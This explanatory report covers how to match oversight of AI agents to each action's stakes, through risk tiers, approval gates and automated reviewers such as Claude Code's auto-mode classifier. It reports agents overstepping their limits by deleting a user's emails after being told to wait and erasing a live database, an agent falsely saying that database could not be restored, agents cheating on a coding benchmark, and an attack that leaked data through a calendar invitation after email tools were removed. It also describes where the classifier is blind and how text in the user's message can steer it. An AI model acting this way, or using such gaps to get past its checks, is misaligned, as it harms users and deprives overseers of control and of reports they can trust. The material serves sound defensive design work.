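# Matching the oversight of AI agents to the stakes of each action

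## What does it mean to match oversight to the stakes of an action?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. Each action is one tool call, such as reading a file, running a command, sending an email or paying a bill. People and companies now give agents access to mailboxes, customer records and bank accounts, where the agents act much faster than anyone can check them. To match oversight to the stakes, the operator rations the checking by deciding in advance which kinds of action run freely, which leave a record for someone to read later, and which wait for a decision.

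The stakes of an action are the harm it could do if it were wrong. They depend on the action's size (a payment of €50,000 compared with one of €50), its reach (an email to every customer compared with a note to one colleague) and whether anyone can undo it. They do not depend on the chance of error, so a large payment that is almost certainly correct still has high stakes.

A tier is a class of actions that all receive the same oversight. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends three tiers in its guidance for customers who run agents, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically. Medium-risk actions also proceed, but the operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions stop at an approval gate, where software holds an action until it is approved. In the AWS scheme a person gives that approval,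 but other schemes may use an automated reviewer, a separate model that permits or blocks the agent's proposed action before it runs.

### An invoice agent and the ways to oversee it

Suppose a company's agent handles supplier invoices and takes 1,000 actions a day. It spends 900 of them reading invoices, looking up purchase orders and checking what the company has already paid. Another 90 are routine record changes or payments of up to €2,000. The last 10 are high-stakes. Some are payments near €50,000, and some change the bank details that the company holds for a supplier. Changing bank details moves no money immediately, but every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account, which makes the change attractive to fraudsters.

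The company can start by limiting what the agent can do. The agent might work in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions affect nothing outside, or it might hold bank credentials that do not work above a set amount. Nobody then has to review larger payments, because the agent cannot make them. But hard limits also stop legitimate work. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling agents by measured risk, argues that current defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in content the agent reads that are meant to redirect it) often gain security by restricting useful behaviour.

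Requiring approval lets an agent take an action only after someone or something has reviewed it. Human review takes time and attention. Automated review takes less of both and can cover far more actions. AWS suggests running it before human review to filter out plain policy violations, so that people see mostly the ambiguous cases.

Logging records what the agent did and who approved it, but doesn't stop any action by itself. Sampling means that a person later reads some of those records, say one routine payment in twenty. This may show that the agent has misread one supplier's invoices all week, but only after the payments have gone out. Being able to undo an action, for example by restoring a backup or recalling a transfer, lowers its stakes, because deleting a file matters much less if it can be recovered for thirty days. But this helps little unless there is a log and someone reads it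 in time to notice the mistake.

### Why the same check for everything fails

Suppose the company sends every action to a human reviewer and each check takes two minutes. Reviewing the day's 1,000 actions then takes more than 33 hours, which is work for just over four full-time reviewers, and the agent spends most of its time waiting. Only ten of those actions are grave, and the reviewers may check them poorly because their attention declines as requests pile up, an effect known as approval fatigue.

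If a company checks none of its AI agent's actions, most days go well, until the agent accepts a forged letter about a supplier's new bank account and sends the next €50,000 payment to a stranger.

Checking a small random sample of all actions works badly. If reviewers pick 50 of the 1,000 actions at random, they will miss all ten grave actions on about 60% of days. With the same 50 checks, they could read all ten and 40 of the 90 routine changes in under two hours.

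That arithmetic depends on sorting the actions correctly, so tiering carries a risk that uniform review does not. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that a harmless tool labeled "dangerous" usually causes only a needless prompt or block, while a dangerous tool labeled "harmless" may slip past the rule that should have caught it, leaving nobody to review the action.

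### Grading the action and grading the system

People also grade whole AI systems. A regulator may class a product as high-risk, or a developer may rate how dangerous a model's abilities are. These grades help people decide whether to deploy a system and with what safeguards, but they are little help in choosing which of its many actions a person should review.

The invoice agent can open an email, find a new account number in it, change the supplier's record and schedule a payment of €48,000, all within a minute. Changing the record has much higher stakes than reading the email. If the company gives the agent a single grade, it has to oversee both actions the same way, with either too much oversight of the reading or too little of the change.

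Grading each tool is an intermediate approach. In Yan's working example, a model reads a tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then labels the tool by consequence, such as spending or deleting. Because the label doesn't depend on the details of each call, a payment tool has the same label whether the agent sends €40 or €50,000. A company that cares about the difference has to grade each call together with its contents. Even then, a series of small permitted actions can add up to a large one.

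### Why software has to hold the gate

The simplest way to require approval is to tell the agent, in its instructions, to ask first. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware), she asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages. Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, but it carried on. In her public account, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), she said, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand.

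The method had worked when Yue tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, The Daily Star reported in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The real inbox was much bigger, and Ahmed (2026) writes in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that it was too large for the instruction that had worked in the trial. The instruction failed because of a process called compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session nears that limit, software replaces the history with a summary, and the agent loses access to whatever the summary leaves out.

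Wang, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the situation in an experiment (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026). Their agent, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, could list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user told it to. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted it into a summary. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

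The researchers also tried repeating the instruction in the user's first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. This is probably the more important result for anyone designing a gate, because the rule was in the user's latest message and so forgetting cannot explain the deletions.

How often a rule disappears varies considerably. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of such instructions on average, while *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that around 81% of 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions survived. The gap is smaller than it looks because the 81% includes specifications of what to build, which summaries tend to keep. Instructions about how to work or what not to do, such as "ask before you delete", went missing about six times more often. On a programming benchmark with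 three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules at each compaction, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Agents on that benchmark also began to cheat before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

Better summaries help. Wang and colleagues built a component that stores the user's constraints separately and adds them back after each compaction. It kept more than 90% of the constraints, and in multiple-choice tests the model then chose the compliant option 93% to 96% of the time. That is a large improvement for a preference about tone or format, but for the invoice agent, a confirmation rule that held 95% of the time would fail on one of the ten daily grave actions about every other day.

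An enforced gate sits outside the model, in the harness, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes as the layer of software that runs the model and supplies its constraints and control points. Yan opens with the Yue case, concludes that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and presents a program that shows what an enforced boundary can look like. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Yan's program sits between the agent and the tool server and intercepts each call. It looks up the user's rule for that kind of consequence, then forwards the call, blocks it or asks the user. It also asks the user if there is no rule, or if labelling the consequence fails or returns low confidence.

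With a gate like that on the delete tool, the first deletion would still have brought up a question on the screen, even if compaction had erased Yue's instruction. The gate's protection depends on whether the label is right and whether the person answering the question is paying attention, not on the agent's memory or obedience.

### An older idea: risk-based access control

Security researchers proposed something close to this long before there were AI agents. In December 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, produced a report called *Horizontal Integration*. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* describes it as a "transaction-based approach" to information security. The panel complained that the rules for protecting military secrets were so rigid that people went around them. Secrecy News relays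 two of the panel's examples in *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). The military treated drone imagery from Iraq as unclassified and protected it with improvised procedures, and staff gave documents too low a classification so that they could carry them between meetings.

JASON's remedy was for the government to decide how many secret and top secret documents it can tolerate losing in a year, then share more information until the risk reaches that level. The limit has to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk and a limit of zero would stop them all. The panel wanted risk raised "to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)", on the premise that withholding information also does harm. It suggested measuring risk in tokens, with one token representing the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document, on screen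 only, for one day.

A group from IBM and the US Department of Defense turned this into something that a computer could apply. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, defined the risk of an access as an expected loss:

risk = (probability of damage) × (value of damage)

Stakes, as defined above, are the second factor. If one payment in a thousand is wrong and the company loses the whole amount each time, a €50,000 payment carries a risk of €50 and a €200 payment a risk of 20 cents. Cheng and colleagues divide the risk scale into bands, which are effectively tiers. The system allows an access in the lowest band and denies one in the highest. In between, it either allows the access with an added precaution, such as closer auditing or a sandbox, or charges the risk to a personal budget that works like a line of credit.

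Hardly anyone adopted the scheme, perhaps because older methods worked well enough while the users were human, as Du and colleagues suggest. The usual method gives each person fixed permissions based on their job. These permissions are often broad enough to allow serious harm. Organisations accept this risk because most employees act in good faith, audits and the threat of real-world consequences deter many of the others, and a person can do only so much in an hour.

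There were practical obstacles too. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a paper on the same problem in military information sharing, lists the need to calculate risk almost instantly for each request, to turn policymakers' intentions into machine-readable rules, and to overcome legal and cultural resistance to showing secrets to people without clearance. It predicted that RAdAC would not be in full use before 2016.

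The assumptions about people do not hold for agents. Agents act at machine speed, do not fear dismissal or prosecution, and, as Du and colleagues note, may take steps that their permissions allow but that a human user would rarely take. Part of the engineering has become easier, since an agent's actions can pass through a tool interface where software can stop them, but estimating the risk is no easier. Cheng and colleagues conceded that any probability they assigned to a future misuse was a guess. They argued only that every access policy already relies on such guesses and would be better if it stated them.

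## How can the consequences of an action be graded?

Software can hold an action for a check only if someone has decided beforehand which actions need one. Deciding this requires a list of the ways an action can do harm and a rule for combining several kinds of harm into one grade.

### Six dimensions of harm

The size of the loss is the easiest dimension to grade when the action is a payment, because the order contains the amount. Other actions need an estimate. If the invoice agent deletes the list of unpaid invoices, the loss is the staff time needed to rebuild it, plus any late fees.

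Actions can be harder to reverse than they seem. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action exactly reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of a supplier's old bank details makes it possible to restore them, but not to recover a payment already sent to the new account. Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had written in it since the copy was made.

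An agent's own opinion of an action's consequences is not good evidence. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It told the user that the database could not be rolled back, but restoring the data worked, according to the UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build*.

Many actions are only partly reversible, such as a payment that the bank can recall for a fee. *POLAR* (2026), a method for checking tool calls, scores reversibility from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, one that people can only compensate for loses part of it, and one with side effects outside the system scores 0.

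An action's reach is the number of people or systems it affects. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, counts separately what an action touches directly (one recipient or all employees) and how much else depends on it. Editing a personal draft and editing the template for company-wide emails each change one file, but the template edit also changes emails that every employee receives.

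Effects on outsiders should be graded as a separate dimension because the company can't order an outsider to delete an email or return money. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades what hijacked agents do on a seven-level scale and ranks any effect on another party above an irreversible effect on the user alone. That order is debatable because it puts a stray meeting invitation to an outsider above the permanent loss of the user's only copy of a contract.

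Sensitivity covers the data an action exposes and the people or equipment it affects. Reading a list of salaries is technically the same operation as reading a list of office supplies, but it exposes more sensitive data. In a starker example from Shang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original scenario and an intensive-care monitor in the altered one.

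The last dimension is whether the action weakens later oversight. Switching off a log, giving administrator rights to a new account and raising the agent's own payment limit cause no direct loss, so these actions score zero on a scale that counts only direct loss. Owiredu-Ashley's scale handles them better because it places expanded privileges above effects on outsiders.

An operator can't count on the agent to make up for a missing check. Shang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that removing the chance to review an action before it ran made 52.3% of the previously safe cases unsafe. The test's design probably explains part of this, since a command does no harm while a confirmation screen can still stop it, but the agents often issued the command even when the screen was gone.

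### Turning several scores into one grade

Expected loss, the measure Cheng and colleagues used, has the advantage of being in euros. At the earlier rate of one wrong payment in a thousand, a €900 payment has an expected loss of 90 cents. If one request in 200 to change a supplier's bank details is forged, and each forgery costs €48,000, the expected loss per change is €240. A two-minute check at €30 an hour costs €1, so it is worth checking the change but not the payment, at least if the reviewer catches most errors.

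In practice, nobody knows that the figure is one in 200, and a new kind of fraud could make it one in 20 overnight. It is also hard to put a price on leaked salaries. And an average doesn't show how bad the worst case is, which matters to a company that could absorb a thousand losses of €50 but not a single loss of €50,000.

Most schemes therefore use scores, say from 1 to 5. These scores are ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying a score for loss by a score for probability can therefore put actions in the wrong order. Suppose the company scores a loss of up to €100 as 1 and adds a point for each tenfold increase. It scores probability the same way, starting with 1 for anything below one in 10,000.

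| Payment | Loss if wrong | Chance of error | Expected loss | Scores multiplied | Scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, to a new supplier | €200 | 1 in 500 | €0.40 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Large, to a known supplier | €48,000 | 1 in 12,000 | €4.00 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Multiplying the points ranks the small payment higher, although the large one has ten times the expected loss. Adding them produces a tie, which is closer to the truth, because each point stands for a factor of ten and adding points therefore roughly corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent. This justification for adding doesn't apply if the bands have a different width.

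*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this kind of inversion among 24 faults of risk matrices, the grids that combine a likelihood score with a severity score. Another fault is range compression, which gives losses of €11,000 and €99,000 the same score of 4 in the bands above. Krisper would replace the matrices with real quantities throughout. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that national and international standards had encouraged the use of risk matrices in fields from construction to counter-terrorism, although there was little rigorous research on whether they improved decisions.

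Some schemes for AI agents use the same arithmetic. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug trials, multiplies a base score by factors for reversibility, transparency and impact on patients. The factors, which it describes as illustrative, were chosen to spread the results apart. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) totals and averages points instead. It gives a typical tool-using agent 25 points, an average of 2.08 per dimension, but places the agent in its high-risk tier because of two dimensions that scored 3: the agent's reach into other systems and the routes by which data can leave.

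It is often sensible to grade an action by its highest score on any dimension. Suppose the company scores money, data and oversight from 1 to 5. A payment of €900 might score 2 on each, while switching off the log scores 1, 1 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives 8 for the payment and 5 for switching off the log, and adding them gives 6 and 7. Only the maximum, 2 against 5, clearly separates a routine payment from an action that stops the company from seeing what happens afterwards.

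*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades medical advice from AI models by the maximum severity of its harms, because severity is ordinal. It also reports how many kinds of harm are present, because the maximum alone can't distinguish one serious problem from four. The equivalent for permissions is to apply the most restrictive rule. In Yan's program, a tool that both reads data and sends messages may match one rule that allows reading and another that blocks sending, and the program blocks it.

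The weakness of this approach is that it can put too many actions in the top grade. Waghmare and Sufi, who also graded by the most serious effect, drafted grades for 536 tools. They put 115 of the 203 tools that do more than read in the most severe of five classes. If a company sent all of those to a person for review, it would recreate much of the overload that tiers are meant to prevent.

### Two published schemes

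Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is a rating of the worst harm an incorrect output could do, from 1 to 10. A is a rating of the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total for the agent's tools. Each tool adds 0.5 points if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes changes that someone can reverse, and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. T is capped at 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the most serious, and those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2.

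Narayanan and Nagaraj's trade-execution agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and 13 tool points, so it scores 35.2 and falls into Tier 1. Their document-indexing agent has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools. Multiplying its impact by its autonomy and adding the uncapped tool points would give 32, which they say would wrongly rank it near the top tier. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and falls into Tier 3, so a long list of harmless tools can't put an agent in a serious tier.

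But the cap also hides differences. The document indexer gets more tool points (20) than the trading agent (13), and an agent with four wire-transfer tools would also get 20. The first term multiplies ordinal scores, so an impact of 8 with an autonomy of 1 counts the same as an impact of 2 with an autonomy of 4.

A bigger problem with using the score to place approval gates is that adding a gate lowers the score. If the invoice agent has an impact of 7, an autonomy of 4, two internal reading tools, one tool for reversible changes and one for payments, it scores 20.2, which is Tier 2. If the company responds by requiring approval for every action, autonomy drops to 1, the score drops to 7.6 and the agent moves to Tier 3. The new score is a reasonable measure of the risk that remains, but using it to decide whether approval is needed is circular, because adding the gate removes the grounds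 for having it. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead use the tiers to decide how thoroughly to test an agent before it runs.

AWS grades actions into three tiers without arithmetic. An action waits for approval if it is high-risk *or* irreversible. This again applies the most restrictive rule, since either property alone is enough to require approval. AWS lets the customer decide what counts as high-risk.

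Taken literally, a rule that holds every irreversible action for review would also hold every email, even a thank-you note to a supplier, because nobody can unsend an email. It seems better to treat reversibility as something that reduces other harms and to grade each action by the harm that would remain after the best available remedy, so that an irreversible action that does little harm gets a low grade.

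### Six actions of the invoice agent

The table applies that approach, with the worst remaining harm deciding the tier.

| Action | Dimension that decides | Harm left after the best remedy | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | None | None | Runs freely |
| Read the payroll file | Sensitivity | The agent holds salary data that it could pass on | Approval |
| Email a supplier | Effect on outsiders | A mistake that a second email can usually correct | Runs, operator notified |
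| Pay €900 | Size of loss | Up to €900 | Runs, operator notified |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Reach | Every payment made before someone notices | Approval |
| Switch off logging | Later oversight | A permanent gap in the record | Approval by two people, or no access at all |

These grades are specific to this company and this agent. A payroll agent has to read the payroll file all day, and a company with €3,000 in the bank would want to approve a €900 payment before the agent makes it.

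Changing the supplier's bank details ranks above the €900 payment, even though the change moves no money and anyone with access can reverse it in seconds. If the new details are wrong and the supplier complains after four weekly payments of €12,000, €48,000 has already gone to the wrong account, and correcting the details won't recover it.

Requiring approval for payments may not help either. Each of the four payments has a familiar supplier, a genuine invoice and the expected amount, so a reviewer who sees only the payment has little reason to stop it. The change of account is the only step that looks unusual, so it is the best one to check, for instance by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

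Switching off logging can't be fully reversed, because turning it back on doesn't recover the missing entries. UT Austin recommends approval by two people, or an emergency procedure, for irreversible and destructive actions. An invoice agent has no reason to control its own log, so the simplest answer is not to give it a tool for doing so.

### When one label per tool is not enough

A company could try to save effort by grading each tool once. The Model Context Protocol lets publishers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that it deals with things outside a closed system. An unmarked tool counts as potentially destructive and open-world. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes these labels as hints that software should not rely on unless they come from a trusted publisher, since a tool marked read-only may still delete files.

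Even if whoever labeled a tool did so honestly, the label can be wrong for a particular call. The invoice agent could use the same tool to upload a supplier list to the company's own archive, which is routine, or to a public file-sharing site, which is a leak. The grade therefore has to take account of the destination.

Blocking by tool failed in one of Owiredu-Ashley's experiments. A defence had removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, and by the usual measure the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini fell from 40% to zero. But in one run, the agent got the attacker's content out by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The standard check missed this because it counted only emails, while Owiredu-Ashley's check caught it by searching for the attacker's address in every action that changed something.

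The consequences of reading a file depend on what it contains. Owiredu-Ashley's scale puts all read-only tools at zero, so reading the payroll file would get the same level as reading an invoice. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) puts access to sensitive data at level 3 of 5, but it assigns the level from the tool's name and description, so a general tool for opening files gets the same level whichever file it opens.

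An action's grade should also depend on what the agent has already done. Model Context Protocol points out that a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. The danger comes from combining private data, content that an attacker may have written and a way to send information out. Once the invoice agent has read the payroll file, its next email to a supplier should get a higher grade than it would have before.

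Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule on 2,158 recorded agent runs. Once the agent has read data, the rule requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a specific action. Their rule would have stopped all 29 of those actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rule required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

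That is a large gain for nine extra requests, but all 11 additional catches came from treating fetching a web page as a possible leak. Fetching a page looks like reading, but the web address the agent uses can carry data out. The runs were also old recordings of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they can't show how an agent or an attacker would have responded to being stopped.

### The same action, allowed or forbidden

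Whether an action is allowed can depend on facts outside the call. A €300 refund to the same customer may be fine on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday because the manager who had delegated the authority withdrew it overnight, even though the stakes are the same. A grade can settle how carefully to check the refund, but the check must cover whether the refund is still authorised.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether automated reviewers approve or refuse an operation according to the evidence. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation in four contexts, two where the evidence permits it and two where it doesn't. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half of the contexts wrong. Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all agreed on 186.

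The main test used 160 of these contexts and eight reviewers. Two reviewers, the general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. That is unsurprising, because the wording of an unauthorised refund is not offensive or dangerous. Three others each allowed 6 to 17 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 legitimate ones.

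A harder test separated the two leaders, using 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, which also supplied the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Safeguard was right 84.2% of the time, mainly because it refused 174 of the 767 legitimate requests. Requiring both to agree removed Qwen's one wrong approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests than Qwen did alone. That might be acceptable for a €50,000 payment, but for routine refunds it would probably lead staff to switch the reviewer off.

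High blocking rates can also be misleading. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with its decision, it failed to give a usable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The software blocked the action each time, so few forbidden operations got through, but only 10 to 13 of the 80 legitimate ones did. Forcing the answer into a fixed format raised the number of legitimate operations allowed to 68 or 69, because most of the earlier blocks had come from badly formatted answers.

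### How accurately can a model label tools?

Labels on tools are still useful as a starting point, because a company can prepare them before the agent runs. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120 for a test, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool from its name, description and accepted inputs. They agreed closely, with scores of 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for data sensitivity and effect on others, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

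A model, Claude Sonnet 5, then labeled the same tools. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. Its full set of action labels matched the human set for 69% of tools. Its main label matched for 90%, which means many of its errors involved secondary abilities, such as a tool that mainly edits records but can also delete them. Agreement was 78% on data sensitivity and 87% on effects on others. Keyword matching, the best of the simpler methods, got the full set of action labels right for 43% of all 120 tools.

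To see what the errors would mean in practice, Yan simulated a rule that blocks one type of action completely. Using the model's labels, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the 14% to 11%. The improvement was small because the model had low confidence on only 3 of the 120 tools. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them varied between runs.

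Yan concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own, which seems right. A company with 40 tools could have a person check every label once, which might take an afternoon. But the people in Yan's test worked only from descriptions, so their agreement shows that they read the descriptions the same way, and a misleading description would have fooled all three.

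People may agree less about reversibility. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft grades for reversibility, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches, 75 of the resulting grades matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The draft and the review relied on different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change before someone reversed it. One co-author's review can't establish how often people in general would disagree, but it suggests that a company should write down such assumptions before it starts grading.

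### What tools do agents have?

How much of this grading a company needs depends on what its agents can do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gathered 177,436 publicly available tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. A model sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. About half of the tools read data and 36% make changes, but the share of downloads going to tools that make changes rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end.

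Most tools that let AI agents act support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Finance is the main exception, with more tools than its high stakes would suggest. The number of servers offering tools that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. However, Stein measured stakes by occupation, using a survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect others. A tool that processes medical images counts as high-stakes because doctors' decisions are high-stakes, even if the tool can't prescribe anything.

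Downloads are also only a rough measure of how much a server is used. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and someone can install a server without an agent ever calling its tools. The data also leave out companies' private tools, which may well include those with the highest stakes.

The most important trend for grading is the growth of general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code. They rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. One click in a browser may open a page and the next may confirm a payment, so a single label for such a tool is of little use.

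## How do deployed agents sort actions and check the risky ones?

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a text interface that can run any command on the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex therefore use a second model to check individual commands before they run. Meta has built a similar check for finished code changes.

### Which actions reach the check in Claude Code

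Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who tired of the requests could set up a sandbox, which took work, or switch off the checks. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of a third option, auto mode, which hands most approvals to an automated reviewer that Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents it as a safer alternative to switching off the checks.

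Suppose a developer asks the agent to tidy a project and delete its old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent starts by reading and searching files. These calls run immediately because they use tools on a fixed list that cannot change anything. Users can add rules to let other commands through, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

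Next the agent edits files inside the project folder. These edits also run without a check. Anthropic reasons that checking each one would slow down routine coding, and that developers can review the edits through version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of the code. However, Anthropic does not automatically allow edits to certain protected locations.

Deleting the branches takes a shell command, which goes to the classifier. The classifier also checks web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the launch of any helper agents.

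Sorting actions this way takes little computation because it looks only at the type of tool and the location of the file. It doesn't measure the stakes, so a harmless shell command is checked while an edit to an important file in the project is not.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and can reverse the first verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

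At both stages, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic removes the messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the tool results mainly to protect the classifier from prompt injection. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to upload a file of passwords, the classifier doesn't see the instruction, but it does see an upload that the user didn't ask for.

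Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse on a test set of overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. This would be a serious gap for the invoice agent, because a new account number looks the same in a tool call whether it came from a verified record or a forged letter, and the letter is among the material that Claude Code removes.

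Anthropic has since restored some of the classifier's context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the classifier could check whether an upload's destination was public or private. It could also see any unsaved work that a command might discard.

Helper agents need an extra check because the main agent's instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so anything the main agent asks for looks authorised. The classifier reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still in view. It reviews the helper's actions again at the end, in case something the helper read has hijacked it.

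### What it blocks and when a person takes over

The March version came with more than 20 rules for what to block. They covered destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using code or passwords that the agent had no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier is instructed to judge what a command does, even if the agent has wrapped it in a script, and to treat a chain of commands as one action.

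Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out the current rules' order of precedence. Hard denials come first, and nothing the user says can lift them. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Soft denials cover actions such as releasing software to live systems or force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. A listed exception can lift a soft denial, and so can a user's request for that exact action, such as "force-push this branch" rather than the more general "clean up the repo."

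Anyone who can add text to the user's message therefore has a lot of power over what auto mode allows. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much agent defences let through, reports that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's message contained the instruction to make the call. If the invoice company's software pasted supplier emails into that message, the classifier could mistake a supplier's request for the company's own.

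Operators can also set rules that apply before the classifier runs. A deny rule blocks a command, and an ask rule always asks a person. Anthropic recommends these over a typed instruction such as "don't push until I review", because compaction can remove the message, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. However, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes add-ons called mods that run inside Claude Code. On a personal computer without company-managed settings, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

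When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the March version, the program shut down if there was no user to ask.

These limits matter because an agent that can keep trying may eventually get a dangerous action past the classifier. If each attempt had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. These figures assume the classifier's verdicts are independent, which is probably too pessimistic, since a classifier that has blocked a command once is likely to block a similar one.

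Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that Claude Code denies an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict, for example because a connection drops.

### How often auto mode is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. To measure misses, it used 52 real cases of overreach from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

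| | False alarms, real use | Misses, real overreach | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

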